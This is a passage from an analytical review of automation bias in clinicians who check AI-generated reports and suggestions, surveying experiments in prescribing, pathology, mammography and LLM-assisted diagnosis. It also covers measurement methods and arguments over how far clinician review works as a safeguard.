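# Automation bias in clinicians who read machine-written reports under time pressure

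## Automation bias and its measurement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Psychologists first described it in pilots. It has become pressing in medicine because software now produces much of what clinicians read. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, where an AI system flags a lung cancer on a radiograph, warns that a patient may have sepsis or drafts a message, and the clinician accepts, rejects or revises the output.

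A radiologist near the end of a shift might have thirty chest X-rays left to read, each shown beside a draft report from an AI model. The drafts use the usual headings and phrasing, such as "heart size normal, lungs clear, no fracture." The radiologist can study the image, form a view and then compare it with the draft, or read the draft first, glance at the image for anything that plainly contradicts it, and sign. Starting from the draft is quicker, and for most images the signed report is the same either way.

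This scene raises three questions. The first is whether clinicians accept a finished-looking report more readily than a bare number or a mark on an image. The second is whether a longer queue makes the radiologist more likely to sign a wrong draft. The third concerns the data behind the draft. Someone may have filed the image under the wrong patient or altered it on purpose, and the model will write an equally smooth report about it. Researchers have mostly studied form, time pressure and bad data in separate experiments, with different clinicians, tasks and machines. The claim that hurried doctors approve fluent reports about corrupted images is therefore an inference from combining several results.

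### From the cockpit to the clinic

The aviation industry automated its cockpits largely to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, asked which errors the automation might add. They and their colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios designed to allow such errors. They defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). This definition describes behaviour, so a pilot can distrust a system and still show automation bias by relying on its announcements instead of looking at the gauges.

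Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A commission error occurs when a person follows incorrect machine output, either without checking it or despite having checked it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, provides the cleanest early demonstration of automation bias. Eighty students completed a flight simulation in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. They knew that the gauges and the map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students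 without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

The students on average put the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, so exaggerated faith in the machine does not explain their errors. Both kinds of error were associated with the belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. In medicine, too, tools often raise average performance while also producing mistakes that people working alone would seldom make.

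Skitka could compare omission errors with those of a group that had no aid, but could not do the same for commission errors, because a student without an aid has no wrong instruction to follow. Few students would probably have made these errors unprompted, since the gauges on the screen were accurate. That assumption is much less safe in hard clinical cases, which clinicians also get wrong without an aid.

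Raja Parasuraman, another psychologist of automation, studied the related problem of complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly, especially when it rarely fails. Complacency and automation bias overlap, and both can lead to a missed finding. They differ in that complacent people have stopped paying close attention to the system, while people with automation bias rely on its output in place of their own judgment. Commission errors are therefore the better evidence of automation bias, because the person has clearly read the output and acted on it.

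*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, 26 from aviation and 30 from healthcare. Most of the healthcare studies dealt with software that marks suspicious spots on scans or interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs). The shorter journal version, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), noted that most research showed better overall performance with decision support, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) showed omission and commission errors in simulated prescribing, where correct alerts also sharply reduced mistakes.

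In a later prescribing experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured how much participants checked the safety of prescriptions. Participants checked less when decision support was present, and when the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors. This measure is closer to the definition of automation bias than most of the evidence, because other experimenters usually record only the final answer and infer from it that the clinician did not check.

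Anchoring occurs when a number or statement that someone has already seen influences their later judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 and found that even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates toward it. Researchers often treat anchoring on machine output as part of automation bias, but it can also affect people who check that output. If a radiologist reads "lungs clear" in a draft report and then studies the image for two minutes, the phrase may still affect what they find. Showing the draft only after the radiologist has committed to a view might help more than telling them to look harder.

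Appropriate reliance on a machine means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a clinician can fail at either. A doctor who ignores every suggestion will never commit an automation error, but will also disregard every correct warning.

### Negative consultations and their denominators

The most direct way to detect automation bias is to ask clinicians for their judgement before they see the machine's advice and again afterwards. In a negative consultation, a correct judgement becomes wrong after wrong advice, while in a positive consultation, a wrong judgement becomes correct after correct advice.

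In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share that direct DNA sequencing requires. Of the 560 assisted readings, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations, in which a correct answer became wrong, and 29 were positive consultations, in which a wrong answer became correct.

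Seven per cent sounds modest, but much depends on what it is a percentage of. A negative consultation can only happen when the clinician was right and the machine was wrong. In all the other readings nobody could have made this particular error, however gullible they were. The rate over all cases is therefore a product:

$$\text{rate over all cases} = \text{share of cases with an opening} \times \text{share of openings in which the clinician gives way}$$

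Suppose clinicians read 1,000 cases with a machine that is wrong in 100 of them. In 80 of those 100, the clinician had the right answer before seeing the machine's, and in 40 of those 80 the clinician switches to the machine's wrong answer. Clinicians therefore make this switch in 4% of all cases, and in 50% of the cases where they were right at first and the machine was wrong. Now suppose a better machine is wrong in only 20 cases, and the clinician is right at first in 16 of them and switches in 8. The rate across all cases falls to 0.8%, but the second rate is still 50% because the clinicians are no more careful than before.

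Automation bias can be measured as a share of all cases or as a share of the cases where the machine is wrong, and the two rates can differ tenfold or more. A hospital needs the first to estimate how many patients a tool will harm, while the second measures how well clinicians catch the machine's mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a share of all assisted readings. Some mammography experiments have planted wrong suggestions, which makes machine errors much more common than in a working clinic. Their rates over all cases are therefore a poor guide to ordinary practice, but their rates over cases with wrong suggestions may be quite informative.

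The older figures are also shares of all cases. Goddard found four studies that reported negative consultations, in which clinicians switched from a right to a wrong answer: 6% of cases in Friedman (1999), 7% in Westbrook (2005), 8% (21 of 272) in Berner (2003) and 11% in McKibbon (2006). Writers on the subject still quote this range of 6 to 11%. The highest figure comes from physicians who looked up answers in electronic resources of their own choosing, which is quite different from being given a machine's verdict. In the studies that reported both gains and losses, the gains were at least as striking. Friedman's participants had positive consultations in 12% of cases, twice the negative rate, and the share of correct answers in Westbrook rose from 29% to 50%.

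The agreement between Rosbach and colleagues' 7% and the older range is weak support for their view that the bias is fairly robust across clinical settings. The rate over all cases also depends on how often the machine errs and how often the clinician was right to begin with, so groups of clinicians who differ considerably in how readily they accept wrong advice can have the same 7% rate.

Goddard also pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who saw wrong computer output with others who worked without it. In three of them, participants read ECGs with or without a computer's printed interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. Participants decided wrongly in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).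 This is the source of the statement that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, a figure that Rosbach and colleagues credit to a later review.

The 26% is a relative increase, equivalent to about 12 extra wrong decisions per 100 cases. The comparison groups, which saw no computer output, got 42% of these cases wrong. Simply counting how often people went along with wrong output would have given 54% and attributed all of those errors to the machine, when roughly three quarters would have happened anyway. The evidence comes from only four experiments, dating from 1995 to 2009, and only two of them showed a clear effect individually. They are of particular interest now because a printed ECG interpretation is a short machine-written report.

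### Weight of advice

Counting reversals works for yes-or-no judgements. For a number, such as a percentage of tumour cells or a risk of cancer, researchers borrow a measure from the psychology of advice-taking. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one's final estimate moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

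A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice did not change the estimate, and 1 means the pathologist adopted the advice outright. The value is negative when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

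Some researchers clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, which hides these reactions. Others, including Rosbach and colleagues, use a normalised version. They divide the absolute size of the change by the sum of that size and the absolute distance between the final answer and the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. The table gives both measures for a first estimate of 20% and advice of 40%.

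| Final answer | Weight of advice | Normalised version | What the reader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.25 | moved away from the advice |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | ignored it |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | went halfway |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | adopted it |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | overshot it |

In the top row, the reader moved away from the machine's report, but the normalised version of the measure counts this as a move a quarter of the way toward full adoption.

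People usually move about 30% of the way toward advice. In a study of general practitioners who judged cancer risk with AI support, the mean weight of advice was about 0.54, which Rosbach and colleagues describe as a moderate anchoring effect. That figure alone does not establish bias. A weight of 0.5 is the average of one's own estimate and the adviser's, and averaging is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own view. A weight above 0.5 is sensible if the machine is the better judge. The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the doctor without reference to the correct answer, so it cannot show whether that influence made the doctor's judgment more or less accurate.

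In the same worked example, the line is at 25%, so the pathologist who moves from 20% to 30% changes the verdict on the sample. If the true figure is 15%, the change is an error and counts as a negative consultation. If it is 35%, the change is a correction and counts as a positive one. Had the AI estimate been 28% and the final answer 24%, the weight of advice would again have been 0.5, but the verdict would not have changed. The same moderate weight of advice can therefore reverse the verdict in one case and leave it unchanged in another, depending on how close the first estimate was to the line.

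### Changes that the advice did not cause

Both measures count a change in judgement as a sign of the machine's influence, but people can also judge the same case differently without a machine. A pathologist who estimates 22% tumour cells in an image one day may estimate 27% two weeks later without AI help. If a wrong AI estimate of 40% is on the screen the second time, that change is counted as a negative consultation.

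Rosbach and colleagues' readers saw the images twice, two weeks apart, and no group read them twice without AI, so the count cannot separate the AI's effect from ordinary variation between readings. Visual estimates of tumour cells are known to vary widely from one observer to the next, so a single observer's estimates probably vary between readings too. An unknown part of the 38 negative consultations, and of the 29 positive ones, is variation that happened to move toward the AI's answer. Selection makes this problem worse because negative consultations start from correct first answers, some of which were correct by luck and so are less likely to be repeated.

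The weight of advice has a similar weakness. A first estimate that is low by chance will tend to rise at the second reading, and if the advice is above the first estimate, the rise looks like deference. The normalised version is affected more because it counts a change in any direction as reliance. A reader who ignores advice of 40% and drifts from 20% to 16% still scores about 0.14.

Experimenters can control in several ways for answers that would have changed without advice. They can ask for the revised answer in the same sitting, which leaves less time for drift, though people may then cling to an answer they have just given. They can add a group that reads twice without advice. Or they can compare people who see wrong advice with people who see none, as in the four experiments behind the 26% figure, so that drift affects both groups equally. Goddard regards negative consultations, in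 which a right answer becomes wrong after advice, as the clearest measure of automation bias, because a person who is wrong after wrong advice may have been wrong already. But the studies that reported negative consultations did not control for drift, so their figure of 6 to 11% is a more direct measure than the 26% but a less reliable one.

### Which outputs read like reports

Report-like output is machine output in the form of a finished clinical document, such as a radiology report, consultation note or discharge summary. It is a draft when the clinician is expected to edit and sign it, and machine-written replies to patients' messages work in much the same way. A sepsis risk score, a box around a spot on a mammogram, a drug alert and a tumour cell percentage are not report-like, because each gives the clinician only one thing to accept or reject. A report contains dozens of statements,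 in a form that suggests somebody has already put them together.

Many clinicians now see machine-written drafts daily. In a survey of 598 general practitioners in the UK, 40% said they used AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note (Medical Economics, 2026). On average, these doctors used them in 60% of consultations.

The two kinds of error are also harder to tell apart in reports. When image-marking software misses a nodule, it leaves the image blank, and a radiologist who then misses it too has made an omission error. A draft report may also leave out the nodule, or it may state that the lungs are clear. Signing that statement is a commission error, although the nodule and the harm to the patient are the same. The weight of advice can't be calculated from a paragraph of prose because it requires numerical estimates. A more natural measure for drafts is how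 many of the machine's errors remain after the clinician's edit.

Most measurements of automation bias so far come from outputs that don't resemble reports, so applying them to reports assumes that the form of the output makes little difference. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning published in October, Sánchez (2026) considered it plausible that fluent text strengthens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

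## The case that clinician review is a weak safeguard

Clinician review protects patients only when the clinician catches the machine's errors. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 1% of patients still get a wrong result, and if they catch 20%, 4% do. Several groups of doctors and legal scholars argue that reviewers catch too few errors for regulators to rely on review as much as they do.

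The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, call it a "fragile assumption" that doctors can look after patients and also reliably correct the errors of complex AI systems. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Deferring to the tool may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool is right. The doctor therefore has good reasons to defer, even after noticing the disagreement and even though the doctor may well be right.

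Others had made similar arguments earlier. *Automation Bias and Assistive AI* (Khera, Simon and Ross, 2023), a JAMA editorial on an experiment with deliberately biased models, warned of the risk of harm. A few months later, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argued in the same journal against relying too heavily on human oversight. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors wrote of an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument most bluntly, saying that review often shrinks to cursory approval and reassures people more than it protects them.

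Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen write in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* that a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan and author of *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), thinks most clinicians lack the knowledge or the time. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) sets out his reasoning. The FDA leaves part of the checking to hospitals and clinicians, and smaller hospitals without specialist staff leave their part to the clinicians too. Clinicians also can't see some faults while treating a patient. A doctor looking at one X-ray could hardly have discovered the fault in a pneumonia algorithm Price cites, which worked well at the hospital where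 its developers built it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) is the usual benchmark for how many errors reviewers catch. In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose categories help decide whether a woman returns to routine screening or has further tests. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a newly developed AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

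| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers most and was surprised to see the experts affected as well, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

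The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% in inexperienced readers' accuracy combines any benefit from right suggestions with any harm from wrong ones. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly without help, the right suggestions added about 20 points and the wrong ones took away about 40. The last column is the relevant one for judging the safeguard, because it shows that readers correctly rated between a fifth and a little under half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

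### Cancers the AI did not mark

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, readers always had a suggestion to accept or reject. Other mammography software marks suspicious areas, so when it misses a cancer, the reader sees no mark where the cancer is. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action*, using a commercial AI and its real errors. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the AI failed. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue as suspicious in another 14.

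On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, equivalent to a drop from ten cancers to five or six. Experienced readers could therefore find most of these cancers unaided.

The eye-tracking data suggest what went wrong. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second with the AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47). Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort when the software had failed to highlight the right area. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that gaze behaviour did not change when the marks were correct. An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers and colleagues, 2025), found that radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and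 less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Searching this way is efficient when the marks are in the right places, but it takes attention away from a cancer that lies elsewhere in the breast.

Checking an unmarked area also takes longer than checking a mark, which gives the reader one spot to inspect. To catch something the AI missed, the reader has to search the unmarked area as thoroughly as if there were no AI, and so loses much of the time the AI might have saved.

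Still, the change in gaze was only about 6%, which seems too small to account for so many missed cancers. A reader can miss a tumour by never looking at it, or by looking at it and dismissing it, perhaps because the software had not marked it. The overall fixation rate does not distinguish between these two failures.

On the 14 cases where the AI had marked healthy tissue, specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Hall takes this as a sign that radiologists are sensibly sceptical of marks. But the AI may have made them recall fewer women in general, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. The software displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. In one normal mammogram reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the three marks scored 35, 35 and 10.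 Six of the ten readers had flagged something on it unaided, and only two did so with the AI. Perhaps a score of 35 reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman, in which case deference to the AI would explain both the higher specificity and the lower sensitivity.

Everyone read without AI first, so a general shift in habits over the six weeks could explain some of the change. But the selection problem that affects counts of negative consultations does not arise here, because the AI's errors, not the readers' first answers, determined which cases counted.

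Taib and colleagues want vendors to tune their software to miss fewer cancers without adding marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more marks. Those aims conflict for any given model, because lowering the threshold catches more cancers by marking more of the image.

### Trained physicians and a language model

One response is to teach clinicians how AI fails. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2026, with physicians who already had such training. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases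 and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

The recommendations were error-free for 22 of the doctors, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six for the other 22. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%.

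Secondary accounts often report these two means alongside an effect of 14 points, although the means are only 11.6 points apart. The 14.0 is an adjusted mean difference (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model that allows for other influences on the scores. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.4 points that also grew after adjustment, to 18.3. Since the adjustment widened both gaps, the flawed-advice group may have had a slight advantage by chance, such as somewhat stronger doctors. That would not be unusual with 22 people in each group.

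Even the adjusted figure probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who read it. The flawed-advice group saw errors in only three of its six vignettes, so if the whole effect came from those three, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the loss among those who did was nearer 40 points on each flawed vignette. This arithmetic is rough, but it fits the wider spread of scores in the flawed-advice group (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7 in the other group), as would be expected if some answers suffered badly and others not at all.

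The trial had no group working without AI advice, so one could object that any adviser worth consulting would produce such a gap. It also had no untrained group. Sánchez concludes that training did not prevent the effect in these doctors, and that nobody can tell from the trial whether training reduced it. The same team has since tried nudges, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

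Clinicians who check the sources behind an LLM's answer may still accept a wrong answer when a source supports it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with an LLM that cited sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer. They resisted 92% of its incorrect recommendations when no source supported them, but only 35% when at least one did.

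Supporting citations also made physicians more willing to adopt correct recommendations (77% against 34%), so it was reasonable to pay attention to them. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the errors that came with a supportive-looking source may have been more plausible to begin with. But plausible errors are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch, and looking at the source seems to have done little to protect against them.

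### Contrary evidence from patients' outcomes

Reviewers who miss an error at the time might still learn from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments, one with 105 physicians and the other with 118. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one after another, all with the same invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

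The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well or badly in both groups. Vinas and colleagues measured its true effectiveness as a difference between two recovery rates:

$$\text{effectiveness} = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug})$$

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

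| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | True value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 outcomes, the physicians still rated the drug as more effective in patients with the favourable label. In the second experiment they also credited a useless drug with a substantial effect.

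Part of the reason is that acting on a label changes the evidence about it. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" ones. About 19 patients would then recover in the first group and 14 in the second. The label appears to have predicted recovery, but it only changed who got the drug. To detect this, a physician has to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and the "high sensitivity" group had only about three untreated patients.

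That explanation does not work for the second experiment, where 70% of both groups recovered regardless of what the physician did. The labels did not even appear to predict recovery, but the ratings still followed them.

The physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of this system's reliability did not predict how they used the drug. Similarly, exaggerated faith in the aid did not explain the errors of Skitka's students. The word "AI" may not have mattered much either. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that they did not present as AI-based. Sánchez describes a separate experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they were told it came from an AI or from a human expert. A hospital that relies on clinician review can therefore miss such errors whichever source the advice is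 attributed to.

Vinas and colleagues offer a more charitable reading of their results. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease or the drug. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and they may have assumed that it had. It was perhaps reasonable for them to defer to it when deciding whom to treat. Their effectiveness ratings are harder to defend this way, because the recovery rates were on the screen and the question was about them.

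Outcomes in a real hospital are much harder to interpret because they arrive late and other illnesses and treatments affect them. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospitalisations showed that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily judge how well the model performed overall.

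### From experiments to clinics

None of these experiments put a patient at risk, and participants who know this may take less care than they would at work. The experiments also left out safeguards used in real screening, such as the second radiologist who independently reads each mammogram in many European programmes.

The systems and their errors were often artificial as well. Dratsch and colleagues invented their AI's suggestions, Qazi and colleagues planted their errors, and Vinas and colleagues made up the disease. A planted error can be easier or harder to spot than one made by real software. Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by using real errors from a commercial product, though they tested only ten readers and one vendor's software.

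The AI systems in these experiments were all wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' test cases, and the AI failed in 47% of Taib and colleagues'. The experiments may therefore overstate the share of errors that clinicians would catch in practice, though the effect is uncertain. Participants who keep seeing mistakes may become warier than a radiologist who last saw one months ago, and AHRQ warns that vigilance can fade when a system rarely errs.

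*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) provides the best evidence against this view, from a randomised trial of a working system. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without the AI, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is a tenth of the AI's errors, whereas the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues went wrong in at least half of the cases where the AI erred. The true rate at which the pathologists adopted AI errors must be somewhat higher than a tenth, because they would presumably have got some of those 120 readings wrong on their own. Even so, the gap between the studies is too wide to be explained by how often the machines erred. Reviewers evidently do much better in some settings than in others, so the evidence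 does not support a claim that they are weak everywhere.

Price proposes relying less on reviewers. As long as clinicians remain responsible for checking AI, he wants regulators and hospitals to give them narrow, clearly defined roles, with training and monitoring. In the longer run, he wants developers to test medical AI for use with little supervision, and experts to audit random samples of its output.

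Dratsch and colleagues' figures suggest when that could be better for patients. Very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, but they also departed from the correct category in 17.7% of cases when the suggestion was right. If *p* is the share of wrong suggestions, their review improves on simply accepting the machine's category only when

$$0.455\,p > 0.177\,(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.28$$

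With a machine that was wrong 5% of the time, these readers would lower the share of correct ratings from 95% to about 80%. The calculation is crude because it treats every departure from the reference category as equally serious and assumes that readers would overrule a much better machine just as often. It also assumes that the error rate is known and stable, which may not be true in a clinic. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, which Hall quotes, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warns that an update to the AI or the mammography machine can change performance without even experienced readers noticing. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of representative cases.

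## The case for following machine advice

If clinicians are often wrong when they overrule a machine, some patients would be better off if clinicians overruled it less. One argument for doing so is that wrong information misleads doctors whether it comes from a person or a machine, so experiments with wrong AI advice are weak evidence about machines in particular. Another is that rejecting correct advice also harms patients, and that doctors reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice.

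If doctors are equally likely to believe an error whatever its source, then the important difference between sources is how often they are right. On many tasks, the machine is now right more often than the doctor.

### Wrong advice from people

First, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) argue in the journal NEJM AI that ChatGPT did not cause the lower scores in the trial in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in its recommendations.

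*Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, describes only two groups, both with AI advice, and no group that received the same errors from a human colleague. The trial measured the effect of the errors, but it can't show whether doctors accept errors more readily from a machine than from a person.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is an older experiment that comes closer to the missing comparison. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine read eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis, which were correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all of this advice, but half the participants believed it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained model, and the rest believed it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing as well as experts in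 the field.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians about 38 points less. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI made no significant difference in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had written it but followed it just as often, so asking doctors whether they trust AI evidently doesn't reliably show whether they rely on it.

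Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice, 28% accepted both, and the rest rejected one and accepted the other. Radiologists therefore rejected wrong advice about half the time, and the same calculation gives about 38% for the other physicians. These figures may overstate the physicians' accuracy, because Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. They also had no group without advice, so the 40-point gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, as the gap in the mammography experiment did.

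The non-significant difference does not rule out an effect of the label, because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Among radiologists, correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 11 compared with wrong advice, and the published margins of error are consistent with the label changing that factor by up to about 2.6. The label may therefore matter somewhat, but it clearly matters much less than whether the advice is right.

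This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the narrow point. It is weaker support for the idea that machines add no special risk, because the experiment varied only the name on the advice, and real machines differ from colleagues in other ways. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, their own account of the work, Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and then discuss it. Software often gives its answer first, and on every case. Machine errors may also differ in kind from the errors that human experts wrote for this experiment.

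A trial arm in which doctors received the same errors from a human would help explain why they go wrong. For a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, the useful comparison is with unaided doctors, because without the tool its doctors would mostly get no advice. Neither experiment included an unaided group.

### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases. A hypothetical reader who combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have outperformed 86%. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

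They had not ignored it. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of how the radiologists combined two pieces of evidence. It uses odds, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds from one's own reading})$$

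The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both this evidence and their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "automation neglect" when people give the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They estimated the weights at 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for people's own reading.

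Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of fluid in the lungs at 20%, and the AI's output is eight times as likely when fluid is present as when it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should rise from 0.25 to 2, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would arrive at only 34%.

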